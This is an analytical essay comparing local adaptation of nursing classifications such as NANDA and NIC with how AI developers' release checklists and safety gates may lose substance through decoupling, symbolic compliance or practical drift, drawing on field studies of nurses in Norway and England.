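# Do AI developers' internal safety checklists lose their substance through local adaptation? A comparison with standardised nursing classifications

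## Nursing classifications, AI release checklists and four measures of a standard in use

Nursing classifications are standard lists of defined terms that hospitals use to record what nurses find, do and achieve. Release checklists are lists of safety questions or tests that staff at an AI company must complete before releasing a model or feature. In both cases, experts or managers removed from the daily work write the standard, and the people who do that work have to fit it to each case. Nurses used parts of their lists and changed them in the process. AI developers now build safety checks into their staff's internal tools, which raises the question of whether local adaptation will leave these checks complete on paper but without effect.

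The nursing evidence for decay is mixed. Some of the main studies describe co-construction, in which a standard and the work it governs shape each other, and local changes often kept the standard usable. Nursing classifications also serve a different purpose from release checklists, since they name work rather than control it. If a nurse chooses an ill-fitting term, the record is poor but the patient may still get good care, whereas an engineer who ticks off a test that the model failed may have released something unsafe. The comparison therefore needs care, because the same small change of wording can have very different consequences in the two settings.

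### NANDA, NIC and the care plan

Most of the nursing studies concern two lists, NANDA for diagnoses and the Nursing Interventions Classification (NIC) for treatments. *Nursing Diagnoses* (Herdman, Kamitsuru and Lopes, 2024) describes a nursing diagnosis as a judgement about how a person, family or community responds to a health problem or a life process, whereas a physician's diagnosis identifies a disease. Typical nursing diagnoses are "impaired mobility" and "ineffective coping". The current edition contains 277 diagnoses, 56 of them new. NANDA is named after the North American Nursing Diagnosis Association, which nurses formally established in 1982 and which became the International Nursing Knowledge Association (INKA) in May 2026.

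Researchers and clinicians at the University of Iowa began work on NIC in 1987. The first edition, published in 1992, had 336 interventions. The eighth, from 2024, has 614, according to the University of Iowa College of Nursing's *NIC Overview*. They include "Acid-Base Management" and "Anxiety Reduction", and some, such as "Supply Chain Management", don't involve direct contact with patients. Each entry has a label, a definition, a code number, a set of activities and some background reading. The book also explains how to propose changes, so a nurse who finds an entry inadequate can try to change it officially as well as unofficially.

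A nurse assesses the patient before turning to either list. Herdman and colleagues describe a cycle of assessing, diagnosing, planning, implementing and evaluating. Their example is a baby born at 27 weeks who hiccups and splays his fingers during a feed, and whose oxygen level drops three times. He is gaining a little weight, which a new nurse might take as a good sign. A nurse who knows how premature babies develop would recognise signs of stress and a shortage of calories, and would consider diagnoses related to both. The nurse chooses the standard term only after this reasoning. Herdman and colleagues separate the reasoning from the documenting, and they warn nurses against picking a diagnosis from a screen when it has no logical link to the assessment. A record made that way can be complete and correctly coded but have no clinical reasoning behind it.

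The care plan pairs diagnoses with planned interventions. *Standardisation of work* (Ellingsen, Monteiro and Munkvold, 2007) reproduces one from a Norwegian ward for elderly psychiatric patients. The patient had suffered a stroke and no longer registered her left side. Her plan lists three diagnoses: anxiety related to confusion, an impaired mucous membrane and insufficient sleep. The interventions include reducing anxiety, encouraging sleep (with instructions to record her sleeping pattern and consider medication with the physician) and healing a wound in her gums, for which she was to leave out her lower denture. One diagnosis may call for several interventions and one intervention may serve several diagnoses, so neither classification fixes which belong together, and the nurse links them. Once the plan existed, the daily report was supposed to record only departures from it.

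That division of labour may change in 2027, when the next edition of the diagnosis book is due. According to INKA's *NANDA-I Nursing Diagnoses*, the new edition will attach patient goals and nursing actions to each diagnosis, a step so far left to the nurse.

### Why hospitals and nurses wanted the lists

For nurses, the main motive was recognition. In *Nursing Interventions Classification (NIC)* (1995), McCloskey and Bulechek, who led the Iowa work, counted about 2.2 million registered nurses in the United States and called the impact of their care "nearly invisible". Nobody could show from the records what nurses did, whether it improved care, or whether some of it worked as well as other professions' treatments at lower cost. The records often did not survive. Bowker, Star and Spasser's *Classifying Nursing Work* cites a 1990 textbook on medical records, which explains that some hospitals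 removed the nurses' notes from the file after discharge and destroyed them once the legal time limit had passed. Accountants frequently included the cost of nursing in the price of the room.

Standard terms were meant to give researchers data they could compare across hospitals, specialties and regions. Managers were also interested in costs and productivity. Ellingsen and colleagues place the Norwegian project in a period when health care accounted for 10.3% of Norway's gross domestic product and governments hoped standard plans would both cut costs and improve quality. The University of Iowa College of Nursing still lists reimbursement and productivity measurement among the uses of NIC, along with research and teaching.

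Listing everything nurses do was risky because it also showed which tasks a hospital could give to lower-paid staff. Bowker and colleagues found that NIC's designers responded by standardising interventions but leaving the finer activities within them open, partly to protect local autonomy. NIC therefore allows some local variation by design. Two wards that carry out "Fall Prevention" differently may both be following it, so a study that counted every difference as erosion would overstate the damage.

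### Release checklists, release gates and frontier safety frameworks

*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* is a published example of what a release checklist may contain. It comes from the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, civil-society groups and academic institutions, and the guidance is meant for organisations that build large general-purpose models. Before release, a developer should test the model for harmful outputs and foreseeable misuse, bring in reviewers from several disciplines where a use is sensitive, change its release plans in response to the results, and record methods and limitations. It should also decide in advance when not to release a model at all. The guidance varies with the type of model and release, so adaptation is built in here too, although the Partnership sets the options, not the product team.

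A release gate is a step in the tooling or procedure that blocks a release until a condition is met or someone approves. A company can have a checklist without a gate, in which case staff may fill in the checklist, file it and launch regardless.

Developers can build checks of differing strength into their internal tools. The weakest is a required form field, which cannot be left empty but will accept "n/a". An automatic test is stricter. The system runs a fixed set of prompts on the model and compares the score with a pass mark, so nobody can pass the test just by typing an answer, although somebody chose the prompts and the pass mark and can change both. A third method blocks the launch command until a named person signs. Its strength depends on what that person reads before signing and who else can override the block.

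The frontier safety framework sits above these tools. It is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. A typical threshold is the ability to give real help to someone with basic scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR, covers the twelve companies that had published such a policy by December 2025. Nine policies set capability thresholds. Nine stated conditions for halting deployment, eight stated conditions for halting development, and only Cohere's stated neither. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. Developers publish a separate document, the system card, with a particular model to report its tests and safeguards. Outsiders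 can see the framework and the system card but rarely see the checklist or the gate.

### Four kinds of standard

In *A World of Standards but not a Standard World*, the sociologists Timmermans and Epstein (2010) define standardisation as making uniformities across time and space through agreed rules. They use four kinds of standard from earlier work by Timmermans and Marc Berg. Design standards specify the structure of a tool or product. Terminological standards keep the meaning of words stable across sites. Performance standards specify a result, such as the maximum acceptable complication rate for an operation. Procedural standards specify the steps to take when certain conditions arise. Ellingsen and colleagues treat NANDA as terminological and care plans as procedural. The AI items fit the four kinds as follows, though several combine more than one.

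| Item | Kind of standard | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| NANDA and NIC | Terminological | The name and meaning of a diagnosis or intervention |
| Care plan | Procedural, written in terminological codes | What nurses do for a patient with given diagnoses |
| Release checklist | Procedural | The steps staff complete before a release |
| Required form field | Design | The structure of the release form |
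| Automatic test with a pass mark | Performance | The score a model must reach |
| Frontier safety framework | Procedural, with thresholds that also define terms | What the developer does when a model crosses a threshold |

A terminological standard is useful mostly because everyone uses its terms in the same way. If each ward means something different by "anxiety", national statistics on anxiety are useless, even if every ward cares well for its anxious patients. A procedural standard can be reworded considerably and still work, as long as people take the right steps. Evidence that nurses altered their terms therefore shows a real loss for people who wanted comparable data, but it is only weak evidence that rewording a release checklist makes it worse at stopping bad releases.

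Model test scores are also a less direct measure of performance than surgical complication rates. A complication rate measures harm to patients, while a test score measures an ability or a tendency that might lead to harm under some conditions, so a model can pass every test and still hurt someone.

### Use, fidelity, consequence and outcome

Four measures make it possible to compare evidence from such different places.

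Use is the share of cases in which people complete the standard, such as patients with a care plan or releases with a finished checklist. It is the easiest of the four measures to count, and even a formal requirement does not guarantee it. According to Bowker and colleagues, McCloskey observed in 1981 that nurses wrote few care plans, even though hospital accreditors and Medicare, the American public insurance programme, both required them.

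Fidelity is whether a standard's content stays the same when people adapt it locally. A nurse preserves a standard label if she adds a note after it, but not if she replaces it with her own phrase. Counting changed words gives a rough measure, but someone still has to judge whether a changed checklist item tests for the same thing.

Consequence is whether an answer can change a decision or an action. It is harder to observe than use or fidelity because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Delayed launches, added safeguards and amended care plans are all evidence of it. A gate that has never blocked anything may be letting everything through, or staff may be fixing faults before they reach it. The most direct test is to enter a failing answer and see whether anything changes.

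Outcome measures whether harm decreases. Establishing this requires a comparison with an earlier period or with similar places that lack the standard, and enough events to count. Patient falls are common enough, but the catastrophes that frontier safety frameworks address are too rare, so the evidence for those will probably be limited to the measure of consequence.

A standard has hollowed out when people still fill it in or report it but it no longer affects what anyone decides or does. In terms of the measures, use continues without consequence. Low fidelity does not make a standard hollow, and neither does a poor outcome, since a checklist may govern every launch but test for the wrong thing. A checklist that staff have openly abandoned is not hollow either, and its absence is at least visible in the files.

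### An invented checklist

A hypothetical company requires a ten-item checklist before it releases a new version of its chatbot. The items include a test of whether the model helps with weapons, a test of its replies to users who mention suicide, a rehearsal of withdrawing the model, and a review by someone outside the product team. A "no" on any item keeps the deployment tool locked until the team fixes the fault or a named executive accepts the risk in writing. Three product teams then each adapt the checklist differently.

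The translation team rewords four items. Its version of the suicide test requires testers to write prompts in eleven named languages. The team completes all ten items, six of them in the original wording, and a "no" still locks the tool. When the model replies badly in two of the languages, the launch is delayed by a week. Measured by the share of unchanged items, fidelity has dropped to six in ten, but the check has become harder to pass. Rewording can also make an item easier to pass. If the suicide test became "Has the team considered users in distress?", nobody would ever need to answer "no". The item would then lose its substance because it no longer had any consequence, whatever its original wording.

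The search team skips three items that it considers irrelevant to its product, including the withdrawal rehearsal, so use falls to seven in ten. The other seven items still lock the tool. If the team is wrong about the rehearsal, users may suffer, and this checklist could have the worst outcome of the three. But most of it still works, and any reviewer can find the blanks.

The image team completes all ten items in their original wording, but an administrator has changed a setting so that the tool deploys on the scheduled date whatever the form contains. Staff fill in the form that afternoon, and nobody acts on it. Use and fidelity are therefore full, but consequence is nil. Of the three checklists, only this one meets the definition of hollow, yet an auditor who counted completed forms and compared their wording would rank it first. If the company keeps the form mainly to satisfy outsiders,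 organisational sociologists would call this decoupling, meaning that a formal procedure runs alongside the real work without affecting it.

In this case, a local change, the administrator's new setting, made the checklist ineffective. If the company had built the tool without a lock, the same ten items would have been ineffective from the first day, and adaptation would not have been the cause. To distinguish the two cases, an investigator needs to know what effect a "no" could have when the checklist was new.

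## Theories of what people do to the standards they are given

Researchers disagree about what people usually do with a standard that somebody else wrote. Some sociologists of medicine and technology argue that a standard works only because its users adapt it. Others, who study organisations, law and accidents, argue that written procedures tend to diverge from the work they describe. Both camps expect daily practice to differ from the text, so finding a difference does not show which camp is right about a particular checklist. They disagree about what effect the difference has, who knows about it and whether the procedure still affects decisions.

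### Local universality and tinkering

Timmermans and Berg (1997), in *Standardization in Action*, examined two medical protocols, one for treating cancer and one for cardiopulmonary resuscitation, and concluded that universality is always "local universality". A protocol is universal only in that staff in each hospital find a way to follow it with the people, equipment and patients they have. It has to change how they work, but it also depends on the existing routines and earlier standards they fit it into.

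Users make most of these adjustments while working, when a patient does not match what the protocol's writers foresaw. Sociologists call this tinkering. Ellingsen and colleagues, citing Timmermans and Berg, report that staff search for a protocol that suits the patient, alter steps, make ad hoc decisions outside the protocol's limits and sometimes circumvent it. Staff also repair one another's deviations, so they notice many changes that the protocol's writers may never hear about. Timmermans and Berg thought a protocol needs tinkering to function, because tinkering leaves room for events that nobody planned for, though it also changes the protocol.

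Standards also need maintenance to stay the same from place to place. *Orders and Their Others* (Berg and Timmermans, 2000) retells an example from Joseph O'Connell's history of electrical units. Before the US Navy could supply Kuwait with aircraft, it had to install standards laboratories there, so Kuwait in effect bought the Navy's volt along with the planes. The volt's apparent universality depends on technicians, legislation, a Bureau of Standards and specially designed batteries. By the same reasoning, sending every office of an AI company the same form isn't enough to make "passed the weapons test" mean the same thing in all of them. The company must also pay somebody to keep the prompts, scoring and pass marks aligned.

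### Co-construction and displaced disorder

Ellingsen and colleagues take the argument further with co-construction, which they contrast with the view of a standard as an "iron grid" that experts impose and users simply obey. Some standard-setters have held a similar view. Ellingsen and colleagues quote a former chairman of the European committee for health-information standards, who wanted standardisation to begin early to prevent incomplete local solutions from becoming established.

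Co-construction can start before a standard reaches its users. In the 1920s, Catholic countries fought to have international statistics treat an embryo as equivalent to an infant, while Protestant countries were far less likely to fight for this. Once users have the standard, they may go beyond tinkering and transform it, for instance by giving it a purpose its designers never intended. The Tromsø ward did this when it began to use its nursing plans to judge staffing needs. Ellingsen and colleagues argue that the standard would not have worked without such transformation.

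These changes can also do damage. Berg and Timmermans argue that every attempt to create order produces disorder somewhere else, and that the two "need and embody each other". Designers choose which part of the work to make orderly, and people outside that part may lose something they relied on and have to compensate for it. In an AI company, a single safety form might draw discussion away from the design meetings where engineers used to raise problems early. The engineers would be the first to notice the loss, while the people who manage the form would see an improvement.

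Two of the Tromsø researchers later criticised this tradition, which they had worked in themselves. *The Standardized Nurse* (Pedersen, Ellingsen and Monteiro, 2011) argues that the tradition stressed local differences so heavily that it made standardising health care look futile, although hospitals do achieve some standardisation. The paper proposes instead that managers impose part of a standard and users put the rest into practice with some ingenuity. This is a more useful starting point for release checklists, since a company can let its teams decide how to word a test and still forbid them to change the lock.

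### Whether adaptation can excuse any departure

If a standard must be adapted to work, then any departure from it can be defended as necessary adaptation. The listed tinkering strategies already include circumvention, so an administrator who disabled a release gate could claim to be fitting the procedure to local needs. Supporters of the theory could treat every success as evidence for it and blame every failure on the wrong sort of tinkering.

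Enticott (2012) studied vets who test cattle for tuberculosis and found that they relied on informal practices that varied from place to place. Enticott argued that these practices held the standard version of the disease together and allowed the testing protocol to "work" (quotation marks in the original). "Work" could mean either that testing continues and everyone accepts the results, or that the vets find the infected animals. A hollow checklist also works in the first sense, and establishing the second requires someone to check the animals in another way.

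The best reply is that some adaptation is necessary, because a protocol that allowed none would fail at the first unforeseen case, but not every adaptation helps. Timmermans and Berg justify leeway as a way to cope with the unforeseen, and that does not justify a change that defeats the protocol's purpose. This suggests judging changes to a release checklist by their consequences. The translation team's added languages pass that test, but the administrator's disabled lock fails it, however good the local reason.

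The reply succeeds, but the theory then predicts less. It still explains why staff will adapt a checklist and why banning adaptation would probably fail. It cannot show whether a particular change was harmless. That requires evidence of the change's consequences, which often only the people who made the change can supply.

### Decoupling

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that laws, professions and public opinion establish which offices, programmes and procedures a responsible organisation ought to have. An organisation that adopts them gains legitimacy and resources whether or not they improve its work. Meyer and Rowan call these shared rules "myths" because people take them for granted without asking for evidence of their effects.

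General rules can conflict with particular cases. A bus company must serve its required routes even when few passengers board, and a government curriculum may not suit a particular class. Managers could refuse the rule, isolate themselves from outsiders, admit that the rule does not fit, or promise reform, but each option would lose them support or credibility. Meyer and Rowan argue that managers therefore keep the formal structure and let the actual work vary. They delegate to professionals, inspect little, state goals vaguely ("Hospitals treat, not cure, patients") and avoid collecting awkward results.

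Decoupling leaves the written rule unchanged, so an auditor who compared old and new versions would find no difference. Staff know where their own work departs from the rule, but colleagues and managers overlook anomalies to save face. Accreditors, trustees and government agencies also tend to accept credentials and categories without checking them, because inspection would disturb a relationship that suits them. Meyer and Rowan describe the resulting confidence as "in no way fraudulent". Committed staff often work hard behind the scenes to get good results, and the theory does not predict whether decoupled organisations perform worse overall. An AI company with a decoupled checklist might therefore still do careful safety work elsewhere.

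The risk of decoupling depends on how easily outsiders can judge the results. Where customers can evaluate a product, they gain some power to inspect it, and producers' survival depends on their efficiency. Meyer and Rowan expect more decoupling where methods are uncertain and results are hard to appraise, such as in schools, government bureaucracies and research and development units. An AI company's customers soon notice if its chatbot is slow or inaccurate, but they can hardly tell whether it would help someone build a weapon. On this reasoning, the company's safety procedures are more likely to decouple than its product testing.

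### Symbolic compliance

In *Working Law* (2016), the legal sociologist Lauren Edelman made a similar argument about American civil rights law. The law left much open about what employers had to do, so they created anti-discrimination policies, equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures to show that they complied. Judges gradually came to accept these structures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they reduced discrimination. Edelman called this symbolic compliance. Unlike Meyer and Rowan's outsiders, the judges did examine the organisation, but they often looked at its structures and not their effects, and the legal standard moved towards what employers were already doing. A law requiring AI developers to publish safety frameworks could have the same result if its enforcers checked only that the documents existed.

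*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) summarises the law professor Ari Waldman's account of how privacy work loses its force inside technology companies. The companies appoint privacy staff but limit their contact with product teams. The staff produce extensive documentation, and following a procedure replaces achieving a required result. Privacy protection remains weak, even though many of the staff are sincere. Waldman concludes that their work "ends up serving corporate surveillance interests". In this account, managers cut the procedure off from product decisions before staff receive it, so the weakness does not come from staff diluting a strong procedure.

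Ahlawat and colleagues also draw on less bleak research showing that employees with some discretion can narrow the gap between policy and practice by finding allies, securing resources and presenting their aims as business priorities. A checklist adopted for appearances could therefore later influence what the company does, if an employee decided to use it.

### Practical drift

Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) describes practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Snook used the idea to explain an accident on 14 April 1994, when two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people on board. Nearly two years of investigation had found no single culprit.

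Bisbey (2014), in *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams*, sets out Snook's explanation in four stages. Planners write rules for the worst case, in which many teams rely on one another, partly because nobody wants to be blamed for a lax rule. Staff then follow those rules on ordinary days, which rarely require all of them, and come to see some steps as unnecessary. Each team replaces the full procedure with a shorter routine, and every day without an accident reinforces it. Eventually a rare event makes the teams depend on one another again. Each team assumes the others still follow the written procedure, although it has stopped doing so itself, and the safeguards fail together.

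The same thing could happen with two teams at an AI company. The safety team stops repeating one test because the product team's filter catches the same faults. The product team relaxes the filter to reduce false alarms, confident that the safety team tests everything twice. Both decisions are reasonable given what each team believes, and neither requires deception. After an accident, managers tend to add rules, which widens the gap between the written procedure and everyday work, and teams start to drift from the procedure again.

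Drift can occur without an outside audience, because people drift from a standard to work more efficiently, not to appear legitimate. To them it looks much like tinkering. The test suggested above can therefore miss drift, because a team may correctly believe that its own checklist item can still block a release even though the team has removed a safeguard that another team relies on. Only someone who can see both teams' routines could distinguish drift from tinkering.

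Bisbey found little direct research on drift and noted that everything known about it came from reactions to accidents. Researchers who start from a disaster will nearly always find earlier departures from procedure, but they do not learn how many similar departures did no harm. The shootdown also fits another explanation. In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, Leveson, Allen and Storey apply a model in which accidents result from inadequate control over safety at every level of a system. On that view, investigators should also ask why people higher up did not enforce the procedure or correct it.

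### Rival predictions for a release checklist

Most of these theories come from hospitals, schools, courts and the military. Extended to an AI developer's release checklist, they lead to different expectations.

| | Tinkering and co-construction | Decoupling and symbolic compliance | Practical drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items that change first | Those that fit the product worst | Those that would delay a launch, though their wording stays the same | Those that have found no fault for a long time |
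| Who can see the change | Colleagues, and often readers of the reworded form | Staff, but not readers of the form | The team itself, but not the teams that rely on it |
| Skipped items under tight deadlines | More common only where the item also fits badly | Few blanks, but thinner answers | More common, and the steps stay dropped afterwards |
| High completion with falling consequence | Unlikely | Likely, and consequence may be low from the first day | Possible if staff keep ticking steps they no longer perform |

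Skipped items near a deadline are weak evidence of drift by themselves, since a hurried engineer may have a good reason to leave out a step. Later behaviour is more informative. People who tinker should return to the step when a later release calls for it, whereas people who have drifted should keep skipping it even in quiet weeks. An investigator would therefore need records from both busy and quiet periods.

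Either decoupling or drift could produce a checklist without substance. A decoupled checklist may never have stopped a release. If the checklist drifted, the early records should contain failed tests and delayed launches, which should become rarer over time without a matching improvement in the models.

If several teams with different products followed one checklist word for word for years, without informal workarounds, and it kept catching faults, that would count against the claim that checklists must be adapted to work. If most adaptations removed a checklist's power to stop a release, some adaptation might still be necessary, but nobody could still assume that it usually helps.

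Decoupling would be a poor explanation if a company regularly delayed launches over failed checks that no outsider would have heard about. It would also be a poor explanation if the company were willing to let inspectors enter a failing answer and watch what the release gate does, because Meyer and Rowan expect decoupled organisations to avoid real inspection. Inviting inspectors only to read the completed forms would not count against decoupling, since Meyer and Rowan also expect inspection to become ceremonial.

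If practical drift is occurring, shortcuts should accumulate as time passes since the last incident. It would count against this theory if teams kept using the checklist the same way through long periods without incidents, or if they routinely found and corrected one another's shortcuts. Bisbey reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization suggests analysing normal operations for risks before they lead to failure. An AI company could do this by running an unannounced drill, such as an order to withdraw a model that afternoon, and recording whether each team does what the others expect of it.

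## Field studies of nurses and the designers of their classifications

Researchers have studied both the meetings in Iowa where a team wrote NIC and the hospital wards where nurses had to work with such classifications. Bowker and colleagues' account of NIC comes from a larger project, for which Bowker and Star read the minutes of all team meetings since 1987, attended some meetings and held 18 long interviews with the team's leaders and research staff. They mainly studied design, so their work is good evidence of what the writers of a standard wanted and feared, but weaker evidence of what nurses did with the standard.

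### Comparability, visibility and control

NIC's designers wanted comparability, visibility and control, but more of one usually meant less of another. Comparability means that terms have a shared meaning, which national statistics depend on. Visibility means that work appears in the record, since a task without its own category is recorded under "other" or left out. Control here mostly means nurses' freedom to use their own judgement. A very detailed list makes nursing more visible but leaves nurses less to decide. Letting every hospital edit the list makes it easier to use, but harder to compare across hospitals.

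The team settled many of these conflicts case by case. It listed "humor" as an intervention and left each nurse to judge whether a joke was worth charting. It left leech therapy out of the first edition, despite adequate research support, because members feared that critics would seize on its medieval associations. The team added leeches to the second edition, once it felt it had established its credibility. The published NIC was therefore already a compromise, shaped by worry about outsiders' opinions, when nurses began to adapt it.

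The designers also expected hospitals to use only part of the list. A geriatric hospital has no need for "Newborn Care", and validation studies suggested that specialties would routinely use between 20 and 80 percent of the terms. The team's rule of thumb was that a hospital should adopt all the labels and definitions unchanged but could modestly alter the activities under them. The publisher was ultimately responsible for enforcing this. A ward that used a fifth of NIC could therefore be following it correctly, whereas AI developers are normally expected to answer every item on a release checklist.

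Some of the hospitals that tested NIC wanted its activities specified more fully, so that software could support nurses' decisions, but the NIC team preferred to keep them loose. Nurses at one of the four test sites said that learning NIC along with a new computer system was like visiting a foreign country where they had to speak the language, and that the country changed every day. They felt that they were going from experts to novices.

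The team in turn suspected some nurses of using a light pen to pick from the choices on the screen when they should have searched for the most apt term. This suspicion comes from 1995 field notes, and nobody appears to have checked it against patients' records. If it was correct, those nurses were making much the same mistake that Herdman and colleagues warn against, and no audit of the wording would have revealed it. Bowker and colleagues make the related point that once a classification supplies the categories for the records, it is hard to show from those records that something is missing.

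### Care plans that accreditors required and nurses did not write

McCloskey observed in 1981 that nurses wrote few of the care plans their hospitals were required to have, and she called "the absence of them" the most convincing argument against such plans. NIC did not yet exist, so its terms cannot have caused the neglect. Nurses had objected to paperwork long before then. According to a 1917 source, whenever record-keeping came up at conventions, some agitated nurse would stand and ask whether she should neglect her patients in order to write about them.

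If hospitals kept their accreditation without the plans, the inspectors must have overlooked the gap or accepted something less. That would fit Meyer and Rowan's argument that outside inspection tends to become ceremonial. However, McCloskey wrote "few" rather than giving a number, and was arguing for a change in practice. The plans were also mostly missing altogether rather than written without substance.

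Ina Wagner, who studied computerised care plans in French and Austrian hospitals in the early 1990s, came closer to describing hollow plans. Managers valued the plans for legal and accreditation purposes, and nurses still had to fill in their old record cards. Wagner thought the plans could not fulfil their potential under those conditions. Keeping two records is a warning sign, because staff will probably rely on the one their colleagues read.

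### A ward for elderly psychiatric patients in Tromsø

Ellingsen and colleagues studied nurses using NANDA and NIC on a ward about five kilometres from the rest of the University Hospital of Northern Norway. The ward took patients aged 65 or over with dementia, senility or anxiety. It had 15 rooms and treated 95 patients a year, who stayed for six to eight weeks on average. It had about 45 permanent staff, and up to five new unskilled workers started each month, so some of the people reading a care plan probably did not know the patient.

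The researchers observed the ward for 80 hours, mainly in the duty room while nurses wrote and discussed reports. They also interviewed eight nurses and three members of the project group that had introduced the system, and held the other four of their 15 interviews with a physician, a psychologist, the hospital's project manager and the Norwegian Nurses Association. The fieldwork began in May 2005, months after the ward had started using its electronic nursing module, when the standard was still new there. Ellingsen and Munkvold, in *Infrastructural arrangements for integrated care*, draw on the same 80 hours and 15 interviews, so the two papers are evidence about one ward.

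A software company had altered the standard before the nurses saw it. It had grouped the 167 diagnoses and 514 interventions then in NANDA and NIC under 12 "function areas", such as nourishment and respiration, which belong to neither classification. Choosing an area cut the diagnoses to about 13, few enough to read through. The interventions remained too numerous to browse, and the training manual encouraged staff to type in a search word as well. A nurse who still found no match had to take "what is closest", as one of them put it. Nurses also had to click through several windows and menus to add each item.

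Both lists are meant to cover all kinds of hospital, but this ward drew most of its codes from a single function area, the one that includes psychiatric problems. Those codes were too coarse to tell one patient from another, so the nurses kept the standard label, typed two hyphens and added their own words. In one plan that Ellingsen and colleagues reproduce, nurses had added to six of the eleven diagnoses. After "Risk for violence against others", for instance, a nurse had written that the patient made verbal threats and behaved threateningly when staff imposed restrictions on him.

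Nobody reading the code alone would have known what to watch for. Ellingsen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off over how specific a list's categories should be. Broad categories save the writer time but make more work for the reader, and narrow ones do the reverse. The additions kept the broad category for statistics and gave colleagues the detail, so in this case local adaptation took some extra typing but barely weakened the standard.

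### One patient's plan

The stroke patient described earlier, who no longer registered her left side, was extremely anxious and often shouted. Her plan changed several times in August 2005.

Her nurse thought reducing the anxiety was the most important task because it would prevent the shouting. But the software displayed all the diagnoses in one block and all the interventions in another, and "Reducing anxiety" appeared so far down that a reader might not connect it with the diagnosis. The nurse moved it to the top of the interventions without changing its label or code, and the next shift could now see from its position what to do first.

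The nurse also had to decide where to put the instructions "talk to" and "inform", which could help with the patient's anxiety but suited the neglect of her left side equally well. The nurse entered them under "Reducing anxiety", then also wrote "explain what is going on" under the intervention for neglect, a change of wording that partly disguised the repetition. Database designers usually try to remove duplicates, but this nurse wanted a colleague to see the instruction whichever heading they opened.

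Staff kept adding to the plan after the first entries on 9 August. On 23 August they added instructions to introduce themselves, to tell her when their shift was about to end and to offer contact. A week later they added the entries about her gums. These revisions over three weeks are modest evidence that the plan remained in use.

On the four measures, fidelity to the standard labels was high, and the changes in order and instructions were meant to increase the plan's effect on care. It is less clear whether they succeeded, because Ellingsen and colleagues recorded the nurse's reasons but did not compare how often the woman shouted before and after the change. The order would be lost if a hospital exported only the codes, so a researcher with national data would not know that anxiety came first.

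### Question marks and repeated warnings

Sometimes the nurses used the plan to record that they did not yet know what was wrong. When they could not tell whether one very disturbed patient was hallucinating on admission, somebody put a question mark after the diagnosis. Staff then added under the intervention "active listening" that colleagues should listen for signs of dementia, delusion or confusion. For a patient who would not eat, they listed things to try in turn, including changing the food, changing the place and asking him each time what he wanted. They made such plans more precise as they got to know the patient.

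The question mark accurately showed that the staff had deliberately left the diagnosis open, and it prompted further observation. But a computer that counted only the codes would have recorded the diagnosis as settled. The same could happen with a release checklist. An engineer who typed "pass?" beside a test might be giving colleagues a useful warning, but a release gate programmed to look for the word "pass" would approve the model.

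Nurses also broke the rule against repeating the plan in the daily report. One report warned that a diabetic patient could not regulate how much fruit and cake he ate, although the plan already covered this. The nurse who wrote it explained that staff read the report aloud at shift changes, but not the plan. Repeating the warning made it more likely that the next shift would hear it. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that the original aim of replacing the written report with the plan had been largely an illusion.

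Even so, the staff generally thought the system a success. A nurse said that people now arrived at meetings having read the plans, so they could discuss the core of a case without reading everything aloud. Another, who covered all four of the department's wards at night, could open a plan and see a patient's main problems at once. These accounts suggest that the plans affected the staff's work, which a completion rate could not establish. But the night nurse belonged to the project group and so had a stake in the result.

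### Staffing decisions and lost notes

The use of care plans for staffing, described earlier, grew out of two items for which the plan had no field. "Going-out status" recorded whether someone had to accompany the patient outside the ward, and "follow-up" recorded what attention the patient needed and how often. Suicidal patients could never go out alone, so both items affected how many staff the ward needed. Nurses began to infer the workload from the plans. A project leader passing a nurse who was updating a plan reminded her to write that the patient needed one-to-one follow-up.

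A standard gains influence this way, but it may lose accuracy. Once staffing depends on what nurses write, they have a reason to describe their patients as more demanding. Ellingsen and colleagues report no such exaggeration, but Wagner found that nurses learned to assess patients' needs in terms of working time where a system attached time units to each task. If an AI company used its release checklist to decide how many safety engineers each team got, the answers might change for the same reason.

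Physicians and psychologists lost some of what the old records had given them. The ward depended on cooperation between professions, and the psychologist often referred to the nurses' long written reports, especially after something unusual had happened. Other staff could also add to the paper version. In one case, a nurse had noted that a patient soon tired while exercising, and a physiotherapist had written underneath by hand that the patient followed instructions less well than the day before, managed to stand up and sit down, walked a round and showed no apparent pain. The new plan had no place for such additions, and the physician said it was mainly for the nurses.

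This is the study's best example of order in one place producing disorder in another, as Berg and Timmermans would predict, but the loss was only partial because nurses still wrote a free-text report several times a day, which physicians could read. The risk was that the project wanted to keep that report as short as possible, so the more nurses put into the plan, the less there was for other professions to read. Nobody measured how much shorter the reports became or whether physicians missed anything because of it.

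### The wards that stayed out

The department's other three wards were reluctant to use the plans. Their patients changed less often, so staff already knew them and had less need of an overview. The security ward had its own plans, on ordinary A4 paper, which served as contracts that staff negotiated with patients. Patients would have struggled to negotiate in NANDA codes. A head nurse from another department said her staff had the same difficulty because they wrote documentation with patients, who lacked the language for classification schemes.

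Many nurses across the hospital also feared that the classifications would fragment their work. At a meeting in May 2005, one head nurse asked whether there would now be two languages, one for the clinic and one for research and statistics. The head nurses decided not to proceed with NANDA and NIC for the time being. When the hospital finished installing the nursing module that December, only the psychogeriatric ward had much experience with the standard plans.

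The favourable findings therefore come from the ward that wanted the system and had the most use for it. They are evidence that adaptation can keep a standard working where staff see a benefit. Staff who saw no benefit mostly did not use the standard, and their refusal was easy to see. If an AI company makes its checklist compulsory, teams can no longer refuse it openly, and unwilling teams may comply in ways that make their resistance harder to detect.

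### Resistive compliance in three English hospitals

*Nurses resisting information technology* (Timmons, 2003) shows more clearly what compulsory use can look like. It is a study of computerised care planning in three hospitals in the south of England, based on interviews with 28 ward nurses and the three hospitals' project managers. The systems came from different manufacturers and used a British model of nursing, not NANDA or NIC. Each hospital aimed to have a complete, evaluated computer plan for every inpatient, but none had achieved this.

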